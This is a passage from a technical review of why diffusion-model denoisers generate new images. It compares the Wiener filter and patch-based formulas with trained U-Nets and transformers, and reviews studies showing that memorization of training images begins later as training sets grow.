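Correlated pixels and local maps could still occur together for another reason, so Lukoianov and colleagues changed the correlations and retrained the network. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 photograph, always in the same place but in a random colour:

new image = x + γ c s

Here s is 1 on the letter and 0 elsewhere, c is the random colour, with each channel drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and γ is the strength. The random colours average to zero, so the mean image stays the same. The covariance in each colour channel gains the term (γ²/3) s sᵀ, which adds the same covariance between every pair of pixels in the letter.

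A W can be weak in each pixel but still affect a denoiser. Suppose the W covers 100 pixels and γ = 0.1. It changes a typical pixel by only about 0.06, but the variance of the pattern as a whole is 0.1² × 100/3, or 0.33. This equals the noise variance at σ ≈ 0.58, where the noise in each pixel is ten times as strong as the W.

The researchers trained new U-Nets with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. A W appeared in both sensitivity maps once the noise was low enough for the pattern to stand out. The stronger letter appeared earlier in sampling, as the formula predicts. A convolutional network can therefore learn to link distant pixels when those pixels are correlated in the training images.

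This is good evidence that convolution does not force a U-Net to be local, but weaker evidence that convolution has no effect, because the experiment did not test whether the U-Net learned the W as easily as it would a local pattern of the same strength.

### A denoiser built from the covariance

Lukoianov and colleagues then used the filter to choose the patches in Kamb and Ganguli's local formula. For output pixel p, they take row p of the Wiener filter and keep the input pixels whose weight is more than 2% of the largest weight in that row. If M_p is the mask that keeps these pixels and deletes the others, the new denoiser is

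D(y)(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) xᵢ(p), with wᵢ(p) proportional to exp(−‖M_p(y − xᵢ)‖²/2σ²)

This is the LS machine with a different patch for each pixel, and the patch can have any shape or be in separate pieces. The mask contains only zeros and ones because a locality constraint specifies which pixels a denoiser may use. Scaling an allowed pixel by a nonzero number doesn't change how much information it contains, so the best denoiser stays the same.

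On all five datasets tested, this denoiser matched a trained U-Net's images better than the Wiener filter or Kamb and Ganguli's formula did. On faces, square patches blurred the features and erased eyes, but the covariance masks preserved them. Letting the denoiser use patches from other positions, as the ELS machine does, did not improve the match.

The covariance determines the shape of each patch, so the formula no longer requires measuring patch sizes in a trained network. The sizes still depend on a cut-off that researchers have to choose. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the formula reproduced 40% of the U-Net's pixel variance with a cut-off of 0.5% and 77% with a cut-off of 5%. On MNIST the lowest cut-off worked best, and Lukoianov and colleagues used 0.5% for that dataset in the final version of their paper.

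On photographs, the new denoiser's images were also less novel than the network's. Their average distance to the nearest training image on CIFAR-10 was about half that of the U-Net's images. Choosing the right pixels to compare is therefore not enough by itself to make a denoiser's images differ from the training set as much as a network's do.

### How much the mean and covariance explain

The Wiener filter can also serve as a simple theory of the whole network, not just of its locality.

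Binxu Wang and John Vastola showed in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) that this theory works well at high noise, and they gave further evidence in a 2024 paper. At high noise, the score that trained networks learned was close to that of a Gaussian distribution. At low noise it was not, and a smooth mixture of Gaussians described the network better than the exact solution for the training set did.

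The networks' agreement with the Wiener filter at high noise cannot explain why they avoid copying, because the empirical optimal denoiser is also nearly linear there. For the training set of −1 and +1, the optimal denoiser is tanh(y/σ²) and the Wiener filter is y/(1 + σ²). They nearly agree at σ = 4 and y = 4, where they return 0.245 and 0.235, but differ widely at σ = 0.3 and y = 0.3, where they return 0.997 and 0.275.

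Xiang Li, Yixiang Dai and Qing Qu (2024) compared networks against the same Gaussian theory. According to Lukoianov and colleagues, Li's team found that denoisers approximate the Wiener filter particularly well at high noise and when they generalize. The finding about generalization is more informative, because it connects a network's nearly linear behaviour with the training sets on which it produces new images.

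Sampling with the Wiener filter can be solved exactly, and the solution suggests why networks trained on different photographs agree. Let z be the component of y − μ along a principal component with variance λ. The sampling equation becomes

dz/dσ = σz / (λ + σ²)

so z changes in proportion to √(λ + σ²). If sampling starts from very strong noise, a starting value of σn ends at √λ n. The final image is the mean plus each principal component multiplied by its own √λ and by a number fixed by the starting noise. Two training sets with the same mean and covariance therefore give the same image from the same noise.

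*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, first released in February 2026, calculates how closely the results agree when the covariance comes from only N images. On average, the filter behaves like the true one with the noise variance σ² replaced by a larger value κ, which solves

κ = σ² + (κ/N) Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + κ)

For example, suppose every component has variance 1 and σ² = 0.01. With as many images as dimensions, κ is about 0.105, so the filter removes components as if the noise variance were about ten times as high. With ten times as many images, κ falls to about 0.011. A small training set makes the filter suppress weak components too much, which pulls images towards the average and removes fine detail.

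The study also predicts where two filters trained on separate sets of images will differ most. The variance between them along a component is proportional to λ/(λ + κ)², which is largest when λ = κ. They differ most in broad shapes at high noise and in fine details at low noise. With many images, the overall variance falls as 1/N, but fine details need more images before they start to improve.

The researchers tested these predictions on U-Nets and diffusion transformers trained on pairs of sets with 300 to 30,000 images each. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied them, and the copying stopped by 3,000. At 3,000, the generated faces were smoother and closer to the average face, as the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared at about 30,000. The theory also partly predicted which starting noises would give different faces. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces of 64 × 64 pixels,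 the rank correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The actual differences were much larger than the predicted ones.

In a more direct test, the researchers split the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances along a chosen principal component. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. This supports the idea that shared Gaussian statistics are necessary for agreement, though the split probably changed other statistics too.

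A mean and covariance are still not enough to make a realistic photograph. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* analyses "lazy" training, in which a network's weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the data's mean and covariance, even after it has begun to overfit. To do better, the network must learn new features or have a suitable architecture, such as one with convolution or attention, or the data must be truly low-dimensional. So even if locality comes from the covariance, the network may have to supply the other structure that a realistic photograph needs.

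### The same faces, different networks

Levine and Weiss respond to both sides with U-Nets that they trained on the same 1,000 faces. Depending on small changes in architecture, the U-Nets copied the training faces, generated new ones or produced distorted ones. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither the statistics of the images nor locality alone can explain these results. In their view, a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its architecture suit the true distribution.

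Levine and Weiss support this with theorems about architectures simple enough to analyse. For a linear denoiser, the generated distribution is Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data. To show that nothing else in the data matters, they trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, then trained a second one on images the first generated. The two denoisers produced very similar images from the same noise, although one had trained on real faces and the other on blurry Gaussian samples.

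Giving the linear denoiser a bottleneck of K numbers replaces the covariance with its best approximation using K principal components. With K = 10 or 100, the generated faces kept their broad shapes and colours but lost sharp edges.

The coefficients of a polynomial denoiser of degree d depend on the first 2d moments of the data, which are averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. A linear denoiser (d = 1) therefore uses only means and covariances, while a cubic denoiser uses moments up to the sixth. As d increases, a polynomial can approximate any continuous denoiser, including one that copies. On faces, a degree-27 version generated some near-copies and some new images.

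The same theorem states that the logarithm of the generated density is a polynomial of degree d + 1. The proof integrates the score, which raises its degree by one. This step requires that each fitted polynomial be the score of a real distribution, and that the distributions at different noise levels be noisy versions of one another. Linear denoisers meet both conditions, but higher-degree polynomials generally do not. The result about moments does not depend on this step.

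The last theorem concerns networks that compress the image to h numbers and then expand it. Their outputs lie on a surface with at most h dimensions, so they cannot match a distribution that fills more than h dimensions. Levine and Weiss write that most denoising networks fit this description. A U-Net does not fit it neatly, however, because its shortcuts carry detail around the narrow middle layers.

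The theorems show that architecture can change the generated distribution even when the training data stay the same. The U-Net experiments show that this happens in practice but do not isolate the cause. Adding a pooling layer, which shrinks the image again, enlarges the receptive field but also changes the network's depth and capacity. With only 1,000 training faces, a small change in capacity could switch a network between copying and generating new images.

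### Where the accounts conflict

Kamb and Ganguli disagree with Lukoianov and colleagues about why sensitivity maps are local. Two results favour the images as the main cause. In the W experiment, a convolutional network developed a non-local map when the data required one, and a transformer without convolution developed local maps when trained on ordinary photographs.

The cause of locality and the cause of novelty are separate questions. The empirical optimal denoiser is built from the same photographs, with the same covariance, and it copies them. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula avoids copying only because they impose the masks. The covariance shows which pixels a denoiser can ignore and still be almost as accurate on new images. But on a finite training set, using those pixels lowers the loss, because they help to identify the training image under the noise. Something about the network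 or its training must stop it from using them that way.

Much of the evidence for the two answers is compatible. Image statistics can determine which patterns are worth learning, while the architecture and training determine whether a network learns those patterns or copies. Levine and Weiss's results contradict only the stronger claim that architecture has little influence on what a model generates. Lukoianov and colleagues write in their final abstract that the primary role of architecture is to capture the locality patterns in the images, which is consistent with some networks doing this badly.

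Shuffling pixels could separate the network's influence from that of the images. Applying the same shuffle to every image only rearranges the covariance, so the Wiener filter works exactly as well as before, although the pixels in each of its neighbourhoods are now scattered across the picture. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net was much worse at denoising shuffled faces, so the architecture affects how well a network can learn the correlations between pixels.

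A fuller version of this experiment would train U-Nets and diffusion transformers on ordinary and shuffled photographs, with training sets of many sizes, and measure copying as well as denoising error. The shuffling should move whole patches of the size the transformer uses. If the transformer learns its own code for each patch position, this only changes which code belongs to which patch, so its results should stay the same. If image statistics alone explain novelty, the U-Net should stop copying at about the same number of images as it does with ordinary photographs, and its pictures should look normal once the patches are put back in place. If it needs more images, or its new pictures no longer resemble photographs, the match between convolution and the usual arrangement of pixels is part of the explanation.

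## How closely do the formulas reproduce what networks generate?

A formula can replace the trained network as the denoiser in the sampler. To test a formula, researchers run it and the network from the same starting noise and compare the two images. If the sampler is deterministic and both runs use the same steps, only the denoiser differs, so a correct formula has to reproduce the network's image down to the position of each edge. Small errors in the denoiser can grow during sampling.

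### Scoring a match

The usual score is sample agreement, r². If t(p) is the value of the network's image at pixel p, f(p) is the formula's value and t̄ is the mean of the network's image, then

r² = 1 − Σ_p (t(p) − f(p))² / Σ_p (t(p) − t̄)²

Identical images have an r² of 1, a uniform grey image with the right mean brightness scores 0, and an unrelated image with the same mean and contrast scores about −1. The term r² can also mean the squared correlation between two images, which is never negative and ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast.

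The score favours blurred images. Suppose broad shapes account for 80% of the variance in the network's image and fine detail for the other 20%. A formula that gets the shapes right and leaves out the detail scores 0.8. If it adds equally strong but unrelated detail, it scores only 0.6, because it still misses the network's detail and the added detail counts as further error. The sharper image scores lower even though it may look more like the network's.

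Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, found something similar in the covariance-based denoiser of Lukoianov and colleagues. To keep a few training images from dominating, the denoiser's code averages results across batches of images in a way that evens out the weights, which blurs the output. Shang and colleagues replaced this step with the exact weights and generated pictures of requested ImageNet classes. The results looked like collages of training patches, and some pictures of a fish contained human hands. With 100 sampling steps, r² was 0.52 for the blurred version and 0.41 for the collages. Neither looked much like the network's pictures, so denoisers with middling r² values can fail in quite different ways.

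### Networks without attention

Kamb and Ganguli tested their formulas on two kinds of convolutional network without attention layers, a U-Net with three scales and a small ResNet. The ResNet was a chain of eight convolutional layers with shortcuts between them and a receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels. They left out normalization layers, which can carry information across the whole image. The table gives the median r² over 100 starting noises for each network, with the CelebA faces reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

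| Dataset | Network | ELS | LS | Empirical optimal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

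The better of the two local formulas scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for every network. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of a denoiser that only copies training images. On FashionMNIST, copying reached 0.80 for the U-Net, presumably because pictures of clothing have similar outlines on a plain background. The CIFAR-10 results are more impressive, since photographs vary more and copying scored only about 0.4. Kamb and Ganguli did not include the Wiener filter in the comparison, so their table doesn't show how much of the match the mean and covariance alone could produce.

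These figures come from runs with 150 sampling steps for the network and 20 for the formula. When the network also took 20 steps, r² on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.90 for the ResNet and 0.82 for the U-Net. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference. Their abstract gives 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and their main text gives 0.90 because the settings were different.

Kamb and Ganguli fitted the formulas' patch sizes to the networks. They chose the size for each sampling step by the cosine similarity between the network's noise estimate and the ELS machine's, and took the median over many runs. Early in sampling, the fitted patches were wider for the U-Net than for the ResNet. This fitting can't explain the close match, because it sets only one whole number per step, the same for all images. That number contains no information about whether a particular starting noise will become a ship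 or a frog.

Replacing zero padding with circular padding removes the network's information about position, so the LS machine should then describe the network badly. For the MNIST ResNet, the change lowered the LS score from 0.82 to 0.36 and the ELS score from 0.94 to 0.77. On CIFAR-10, the LS score fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, and the ELS score hardly changed. Position matters more for MNIST digits, which are always centered in the image.

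The CelebA U-Net is the only network in the table that the LS machine described better than the ELS machine did. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the U-Net's large receptive field, which reaches the image borders from every pixel and so indicates where each pixel is. The ResNet's receptive field is too small to reach the borders from pixels near the centre. Position is useful for CelebA because eyes, noses and mouths appear in similar places in every picture. The U-Net's faces were better structured than the ResNet's, and the LS machine's were better structured than the ELS machine's.

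Some convolutional networks can learn to depart from equivariance when doing so helps them model the images. The U-Net could work out positions in the same way on the other three datasets, but it apparently made little use of this ability away from the borders.

### Extra sleeves and trouser legs

The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The ELS machine produced the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli show this in selected pictures and do not report how often the two make the same mistake.

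A third leg can form late in sampling because distant regions of the image are not coordinated at that stage. During roughly the last third of sampling, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, too narrow to include both existing legs.

These shared mistakes are stronger evidence for the theory than the same r² on ordinary pictures would be. The training set contains no trousers with three legs, so the formula can't have reproduced them just by generating typical images. Kamb and Ganguli mention the wrong numbers of fingers and limbs in other AI-generated images as a related problem, but the test covered only small pictures of clothing.

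### Averaging overlapping patches

Niedoba and colleagues independently developed a similar patch method and tested it on four networks with attention, all trained on CIFAR-10: two U-Nets (DDPM++ and NCSN++) and two transformers (a diffusion transformer and U-ViT).

On noisy training images, the networks' outputs were close to those of the empirical optimal denoiser at low and high noise but differed from them between about σ = 0.3 and σ = 10. Around σ = 3, where the difference was large, the networks' outputs resembled one another much more than they resembled the optimal denoiser's output.

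Niedoba and colleagues also measured the networks' sensitivity maps, averaging each over 1,000 noisy images. For DDPM++, half of the total sensitivity lay within a 13 × 13 pixel patch at σ = 30 and a 3 × 3 pixel patch at σ = 0.03. NCSN++ and the diffusion transformer showed the same trend.

A local network can match the optimal denoiser at low noise because a small patch of a noisy training image is usually enough to identify the image. At very high noise, both return roughly the average image. A local denoiser is therefore less accurate than the optimal one on the training images mainly at intermediate noise levels, which is where the networks differed from the optimal denoiser.

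Niedoba and colleagues found that patch averages were closer to the networks' outputs than the optimal denoiser was, for the noisy images that arise during sampling at noise levels below about σ = 3.

They turned this into a complete denoiser called a patch set posterior composite (PSPC). It estimates each whole patch, not just its centre, by averaging the same patch from all training images, with weights calculated as in the LS machine. It then overlays these estimates and takes their mean at each pixel. With 3 × 3 patches, a pixel away from the border gets nine estimates, whereas the LS machine uses only the one from the patch centred on that pixel.

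PSPC-Square uses square patches. PSPC-Flex chooses the pixels in each patch from the sensitivity maps, taking the most sensitive first until they account for a set share of the total sensitivity. Its patches can therefore have any shape, but finding them requires a trained network.

In tests of single denoising steps between σ = 0.3 and σ = 3, both versions were generally closer to DDPM++ than the Wiener filter was, and PSPC-Flex was usually the closer of the two. Niedoba and colleagues then generated complete CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 shared starting noises and compared them using SSCD, the copy-detection network. The average similarity to the networks' images was 0.55 for PSPC-Flex and 0.34 for both the Wiener filter and the empirical optimal denoiser. PSPC-Flex's average was just below the 0.6 threshold above which Zhang and colleagues had counted two images as matching.

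The images were still visibly worse than the networks'. On faces, PSPC-Flex often reproduced the hair colour and background but added distortions. Its error at each step was small, but errors from the middle of sampling changed the input to every later step.

### Three choices behind every patch formula

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood put these methods into a common framework in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, from May 2026. Each method computes many weighted averages of images and combines them. For one of these averages, the weight of image xᵢ is proportional to

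exp(−Σ_j q(j) (y(j) − xᵢ(j))² / 2σ²)

where j runs over all pixel values. The number q(j) sets how much a difference at j counts. If every q(j) is 1, the result is the empirical optimal denoiser, and if q is 1 inside a patch and 0 outside it, only the patch matters. A method also has to choose how much each average contributes to each output pixel, and which images to average. The table gives these three choices for the existing formulas.

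| Method | Pixels compared | Estimates used for an output pixel | Images averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS | square patch | the one centred on the pixel | training images |
| ELS | square patch | the one centred on the pixel | training images and shifted copies |
| PSPC-Square | square patch | all that cover the pixel, equally | training images |
| PSPC-Flex | most sensitive pixels in a network | all that cover the pixel, equally | training images |
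| Lukoianov and colleagues | largest weights in the Wiener filter | the one made for the pixel | training images |

All five methods either count a pixel fully or ignore it, but trained networks respond gradually less to pixels further away. The researchers therefore let the pixel weights, q, take any value from zero upwards and fitted them to the outputs of DDPM++. During fitting, they left out the training images they had used to make the noisy inputs, because otherwise very large weights would have picked out the original image.

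Gradual weights reduced the error of all three methods tested (PSPC-Square, PSPC-Flex and the method of Lukoianov and colleagues), mostly at intermediate noise. Letting the averages mix in any proportion also helped all three. The method of Lukoianov and colleagues benefited most because it had not mixed them at all.

The researchers tested which symmetries are useful by adding transformed copies of the training images to PSPC-Flex. At low noise, every kind of copy improved the match, including shifted, rotated and upside-down ones, because a small patch of a rotated photograph is still a plausible piece of texture. At higher noise, the patches cover more of the picture, and some of these copies made the match worse. Only left-right mirror images and images generated by DDPM++ helped consistently.

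### All the formulas against one network

The researchers used the framework to run all the methods under the same conditions. They generated images from 1,000 starting noises and compared them with those of NCSN++, a U-Net with attention. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and two sets of 64 × 64 pixel images, FFHQ (portraits) and AFHQ (animal faces). The table shows squared errors multiplied by 100, with brightness measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

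| Method | CIFAR-10 r² | CIFAR-10 squared error | FFHQ r² | AFHQ r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical optimal denoiser | −0.14 | 17.9 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| LS | 0.58 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| ELS | 0.66 | 6.1 | not run | not run |
| PSPC-Square | 0.57 | 5.6 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| PSPC-Flex | 0.67 | 4.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
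| Tuned PSPC-Flex with generated images | 0.76 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Another network (DDPM++) | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The Wiener filter had a higher r² with the CIFAR-10 network than any of the five earlier patch formulas, even though it doesn't compare patches. But PSPC-Flex and the method of Lukoianov and colleagues had clearly lower squared error than the Wiener filter. LS and ELS did worse than the filter on both measures.

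If the researchers had computed r² for all the images together, the two rankings would have to agree. The disagreement implies that they computed it for each image and averaged the results, which gives more weight to errors on low-contrast images. For example, if two images have variances of 0.30 and 0.05, a formula with squared errors of 0.06 and 0.01 scores 0.8 on both. A formula with errors of 0.03 and 0.02 has a lower average error, but it scores 0.9 and 0.6, an average of only 0.75. So the patch methods seem to do relatively well on high-contrast images and the Wiener filter on plainer ones.

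Some scores depend heavily on settings. For AFHQ, the benchmark used the 2% cut-off for choosing pixels that Lukoianov and colleagues recommend. Raising it to 5% increased r² from 0.38 to 0.67, almost the same as the Wiener filter's score. That one change made more difference than most of the changes of method in the table.

### How much does patch matching add?

Because the Wiener filter also scores highly, an r² of about 0.7 is not good evidence for patch matching. Much of the agreement is in broad areas of light, dark and colour, which the mean and covariance already predict. Kamb and Ganguli's scores of 0.9 and above for attention-free networks are harder to explain this way, but only a direct comparison with the Wiener filter could show whether they are evidence for patch matching.

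Squared error gives a rough measure of what the patches add. On CIFAR-10, two trained networks differ by 1.5, while the Wiener filter differs from NCSN++ by 5.5. PSPC-Flex, at 4.2, closes about a third of the gap between those two figures, and the tuned version closes a little under half. The patch methods have a larger advantage over the Wiener filter on SSCD, probably because it depends less on exact pixel values and more on recognisable features. In the benchmark's sample pictures, the Wiener filter's images had exaggerated colours. The patch methods captured the main structure but added fine-grained artefacts, and distant parts of a picture often did not fit together.

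By the framework's definitions, the tuned version has about 3 million comparison weights and as many mixing weights at each of 18 noise levels for CIFAR-10, or more than 100 million in total. The researchers fitted all of them to a trained network and also added that network's own pictures to the average, so the tuned version does not predict images from the training set in the way the older formulas do. Testing on a different network guards against some overfitting, but the test is weakened because the two networks, DDPM++ and NCSN++, generate very similar images. The result is more useful as an estimate of how closely formulas of this type can match a network. Even with so many fitted weights, r² rose only from 0.67 to 0.76, well short of the 0.93 between the two networks.

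One likely limitation is that q depends on the noise level but not on the noisy image, so a pixel on the edge of a face gets the same neighbourhood whichever way the edge runs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that a trained denoiser's patterns follow the contours of each image, which a fixed neighbourhood can't do. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* proposes letting q vary with the input and comparing pixels in a way that accounts for correlations between them, rather than comparing each one separately.

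More varied photographs are harder to match. Shang and colleagues ran the covariance-based method on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. To make this practical, they limited the full comparison at each step to the 5–10% of training images closest to the current noisy image. With 100 sampling steps, the method reached an r² of 0.58 when the class was fixed and 0.51 when it was not.

### Why the later scores are lower

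On CIFAR-10, the ELS machine scored 0.90 to 0.95 in Kamb and Ganguli's tests and 0.66 in the 2026 benchmark. Attention is the obvious difference between the two, and the machine's score in Kamb and Ganguli's tests fell to 0.77 on a U-Net with attention.

But attention doesn't fully explain the low scores. Shang and colleagues tested the formulas against a CIFAR-10 U-Net without its attention layers. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the Wiener filter and 0.67 for the method of Lukoianov and colleagues. Against two networks from Karras and colleagues, the scores were 0.35 to 0.39, 0.46 to 0.47 and 0.59 to 0.60, in the same order. The type of network changed the scores by less than 0.1, but Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored about half as much as it had in their own test on a U-Net without attention.

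The tests differ in several other ways:

| | Kamb and Ganguli | *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noises | 100 | 1,000 | 128 |
| Reported r² | median | mean | mean |
| Sampling on CIFAR-10 | 20 steps for the formula, 150 for the network | 35 denoiser evaluations | 10 steps |

A few very bad matches can pull down a mean, but how bad they are doesn't affect a median. Kamb and Ganguli also chose the patch sizes by following each network during sampling. The benchmark used sizes chosen on noisy test photographs, with DDPM++ rather than the network it later tested. Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR-10 networks generated images of a requested class, and the formula averaged only training images of that class. The benchmark averaged over the whole training set, which gives a formula more ways to select the wrong patch.

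The definition of r² may differ too. Kamb and Ganguli label their scores as correlations, and the empirical optimal denoiser gets about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 in their tables, but −0.14 in the benchmark and −0.40 in the tests by Shang and colleagues. If two images have the same mean and contrast and a correlation of ρ, r² is ρ² when it means the squared correlation and 2ρ − 1 when it means the coefficient of determination. These are 0.16 and −0.2 at ρ = 0.4, but both are about 0.90 at ρ = 0.95. The definition could therefore explain much of the disagreement about the empirical optimal denoiser, but it can explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.66 only if the formula's images also have the wrong brightness or contrast.

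None of the three studies changes these conditions one at a time. A fair test of how much attention matters would compare the same U-Net trained with and without it, using the same labels, sampling steps, patch-size calibration and score. Adding the Wiener filter to that comparison would also show how much of the formulas' match with attention-free networks comes from patches.

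## Does training stop before the network learns to copy?

The patch formulas avoid copying because they restrict which pixels the denoiser can use. Many trained networks have no such restriction. A U-Net with attention or a wide receptive field can come close to the empirical optimal denoiser, and does when the training set is small. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that such a network would often copy a large training set too, but that training normally ends long before this happens. They say the network first learns what the images have in common and only much later learns the details of individual images.

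### Two time scales

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces at 32 × 32 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights after each batch of training images, and each adjustment is one training step. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces, measured FID and counted copies with the one-third rule.

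Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 faces, the network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million steps. With about 330 images, copying would begin just as quality stops improving. With more images, the network generates new faces at its best quality for a period before copying begins, and this period lengthens by roughly 300 steps for each added image.

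The errors on training and test images were nearly equal at first and separated some time before the first copies appeared, so a network has to overfit for a while before it starts copying. For networks trained on 32,768 faces, the two errors were still close after 11 million steps. Doubling a network's width halved the training time it needed to produce good images and the time before it began copying, though the networks had only 1 to 16 million parameters.

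A network trained on more images takes longer to start copying them, even when it sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 faces and used every face at every step, so at any given step all the networks had seen each of their images equally often. The time to copying still grew in proportion to the number of images.

### Why more images delay copying

To explain the delay, Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a network simple enough to solve:

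s(y) = (1/√p) A φ(Wy/√d)

Here s estimates the score of a noisy image y with d pixels, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and p is the number of hidden units. The weights W are random and stay fixed, so training changes only A. This is called a random-features model.

The training loss is quadratic in A, so the training equation has an exact solution. Let U be the table of how strongly each pair of hidden units responds together to the noisy training images. Along an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue λ, training for a time τ covers the fraction

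1 − exp(−cλτ)

of the distance to the minimum, where c is the same for every direction. Suppose cλ is 1 for one direction and 0.01 for another. At τ = 5, training has covered 99% of the distance along the first direction but only 5% along the second, which doesn't reach 99% until about τ = 500.

The eigenvalues at low noise fall into distinct groups when hidden units far outnumber training images and training images far outnumber pixels. The table shows these groups for N training images.

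| Number of directions | Typical eigenvalue | Effect of learning them |
|---|---|---|
| d | proportional to p/d | training and test error both fall |
| N | proportional to p/N | training error falls and test error rises |
| the remaining p − N − d | independent of N | neither error changes |

The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so the directions that reduce only the training error take longer than the useful ones by a factor proportional to N/d. Adding images therefore slows overfitting without slowing useful learning. The model uses Gaussian data, which have none of the structure of photographs, so it explains the delay but not which features of photographs a network learns first.

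Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same scaling independently and give a more intuitive reason for it. To copy an image at low noise, a denoiser needs a correction that applies only very close to that image. This correction improves the result for just one of the N images, so it has only about 1/N of the influence on the training loss that a correction shared by all the images would have. For kernel methods, which describe lazy training, they calculate that fitting these corrections takes a time of at least the order of

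N / σ^ν

where ν depends on the type of network. Learning them therefore takes longest at the lowest noise levels. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer, the time was proportional to N/σ, even when the weights moved far enough for the network to learn new features.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the slow directions to the way diffusion training reuses images. In their setup, each training image is paired with m fixed noise patterns. They study a matrix that records how strongly a training step on one noisy image changes the network's output on another. Its useful eigenvalues are proportional to Nm/d. When m is greater than 1, the matrix also has a group of eigenvalues proportional to m, whose eigenvectors follow the noise added to individual images. Ordinary supervised learning lacks this group because it corresponds to m = 1.

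The time to learn a direction is proportional to Nm/(dλ), which is constant for the useful group and proportional to N/d for the other. The number of noisy versions of each image, m, cancels out in both cases, so it doesn't determine when copying begins, although copying does require several versions. This fits the experiment that used every face at every step.

These calculations assume lazy training, but Urfin and colleagues also tested U-Nets that learn features. They found that a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed copying. This is stronger evidence than a matching time scale because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

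### Stopping large models early

Even a network large enough to copy its whole training set can generate new images if copying starts late and training stops before then. Favero and colleagues tested this with U-Nets of about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the models with smaller training sets produced only copies, while the model trained on 16,384 images produced about 1% copies. When the researchers stopped training this last model as its training and test errors separated, it produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4, close to its best. So capacity alone, which some of the earlier accounts emphasised, doesn't determine whether a model copies.

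They found the same proportionality in a text model and in Stable Diffusion when they trained the finished model further on a small set of new images (fine-tuning).

Early stopping also changes how to interpret the split-data experiment, in which Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared networks only at the end of training. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of only 2,048 faces and compared them throughout training. At first, the networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise. Once copying began, their outputs diverged, with each network's faces moving towards its own training images. Networks trained on small sets can therefore learn a common function and later lose it.

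### The CIFAR-10 sweeps

Marion and Wu varied four settings in U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10: 2,048 to 16,384 training images, 3 to 201 million parameters, batches of 16 to 128 images, and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. They took copying to begin when the test error separates from the training error. They measured fidelity with FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions of image features along many directions. The table summarises the results.

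| Change | Onset of copying | Best fidelity before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | later, in proportion | better |
| More parameters | sooner | better |
| Larger batches | sooner, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Higher learning rate | later, after allowing for the larger steps | better |

The ratio of parameters to images doesn't by itself explain the results for dataset size and model size. Adding images lowers the ratio and adding parameters raises it, yet both improve fidelity.

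Marion and Wu's result on batch size conflicts with the other studies. They found that doubling the batch halves the number of steps before copying, which implies that copying starts after the network has processed each image a fixed number of times. In Favero and colleagues' simulations, the number of steps was the same for small batches and for the whole training set. Bonnaire and colleagues' network processed every image at every step, so a fixed number of passes would mean that copying started after the same number of steps for any training-set size N, but the number of steps varied with N.

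The optimizer may account for part of the difference. Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Small batches give noisier gradients, so Adam may make less progress per step with them. But Bonnaire and colleagues also tried Adam on a small artificial dataset, using all the data at every step, and the number of steps still grew with N. No one has compared small and full batches in the same image network with both optimizers.

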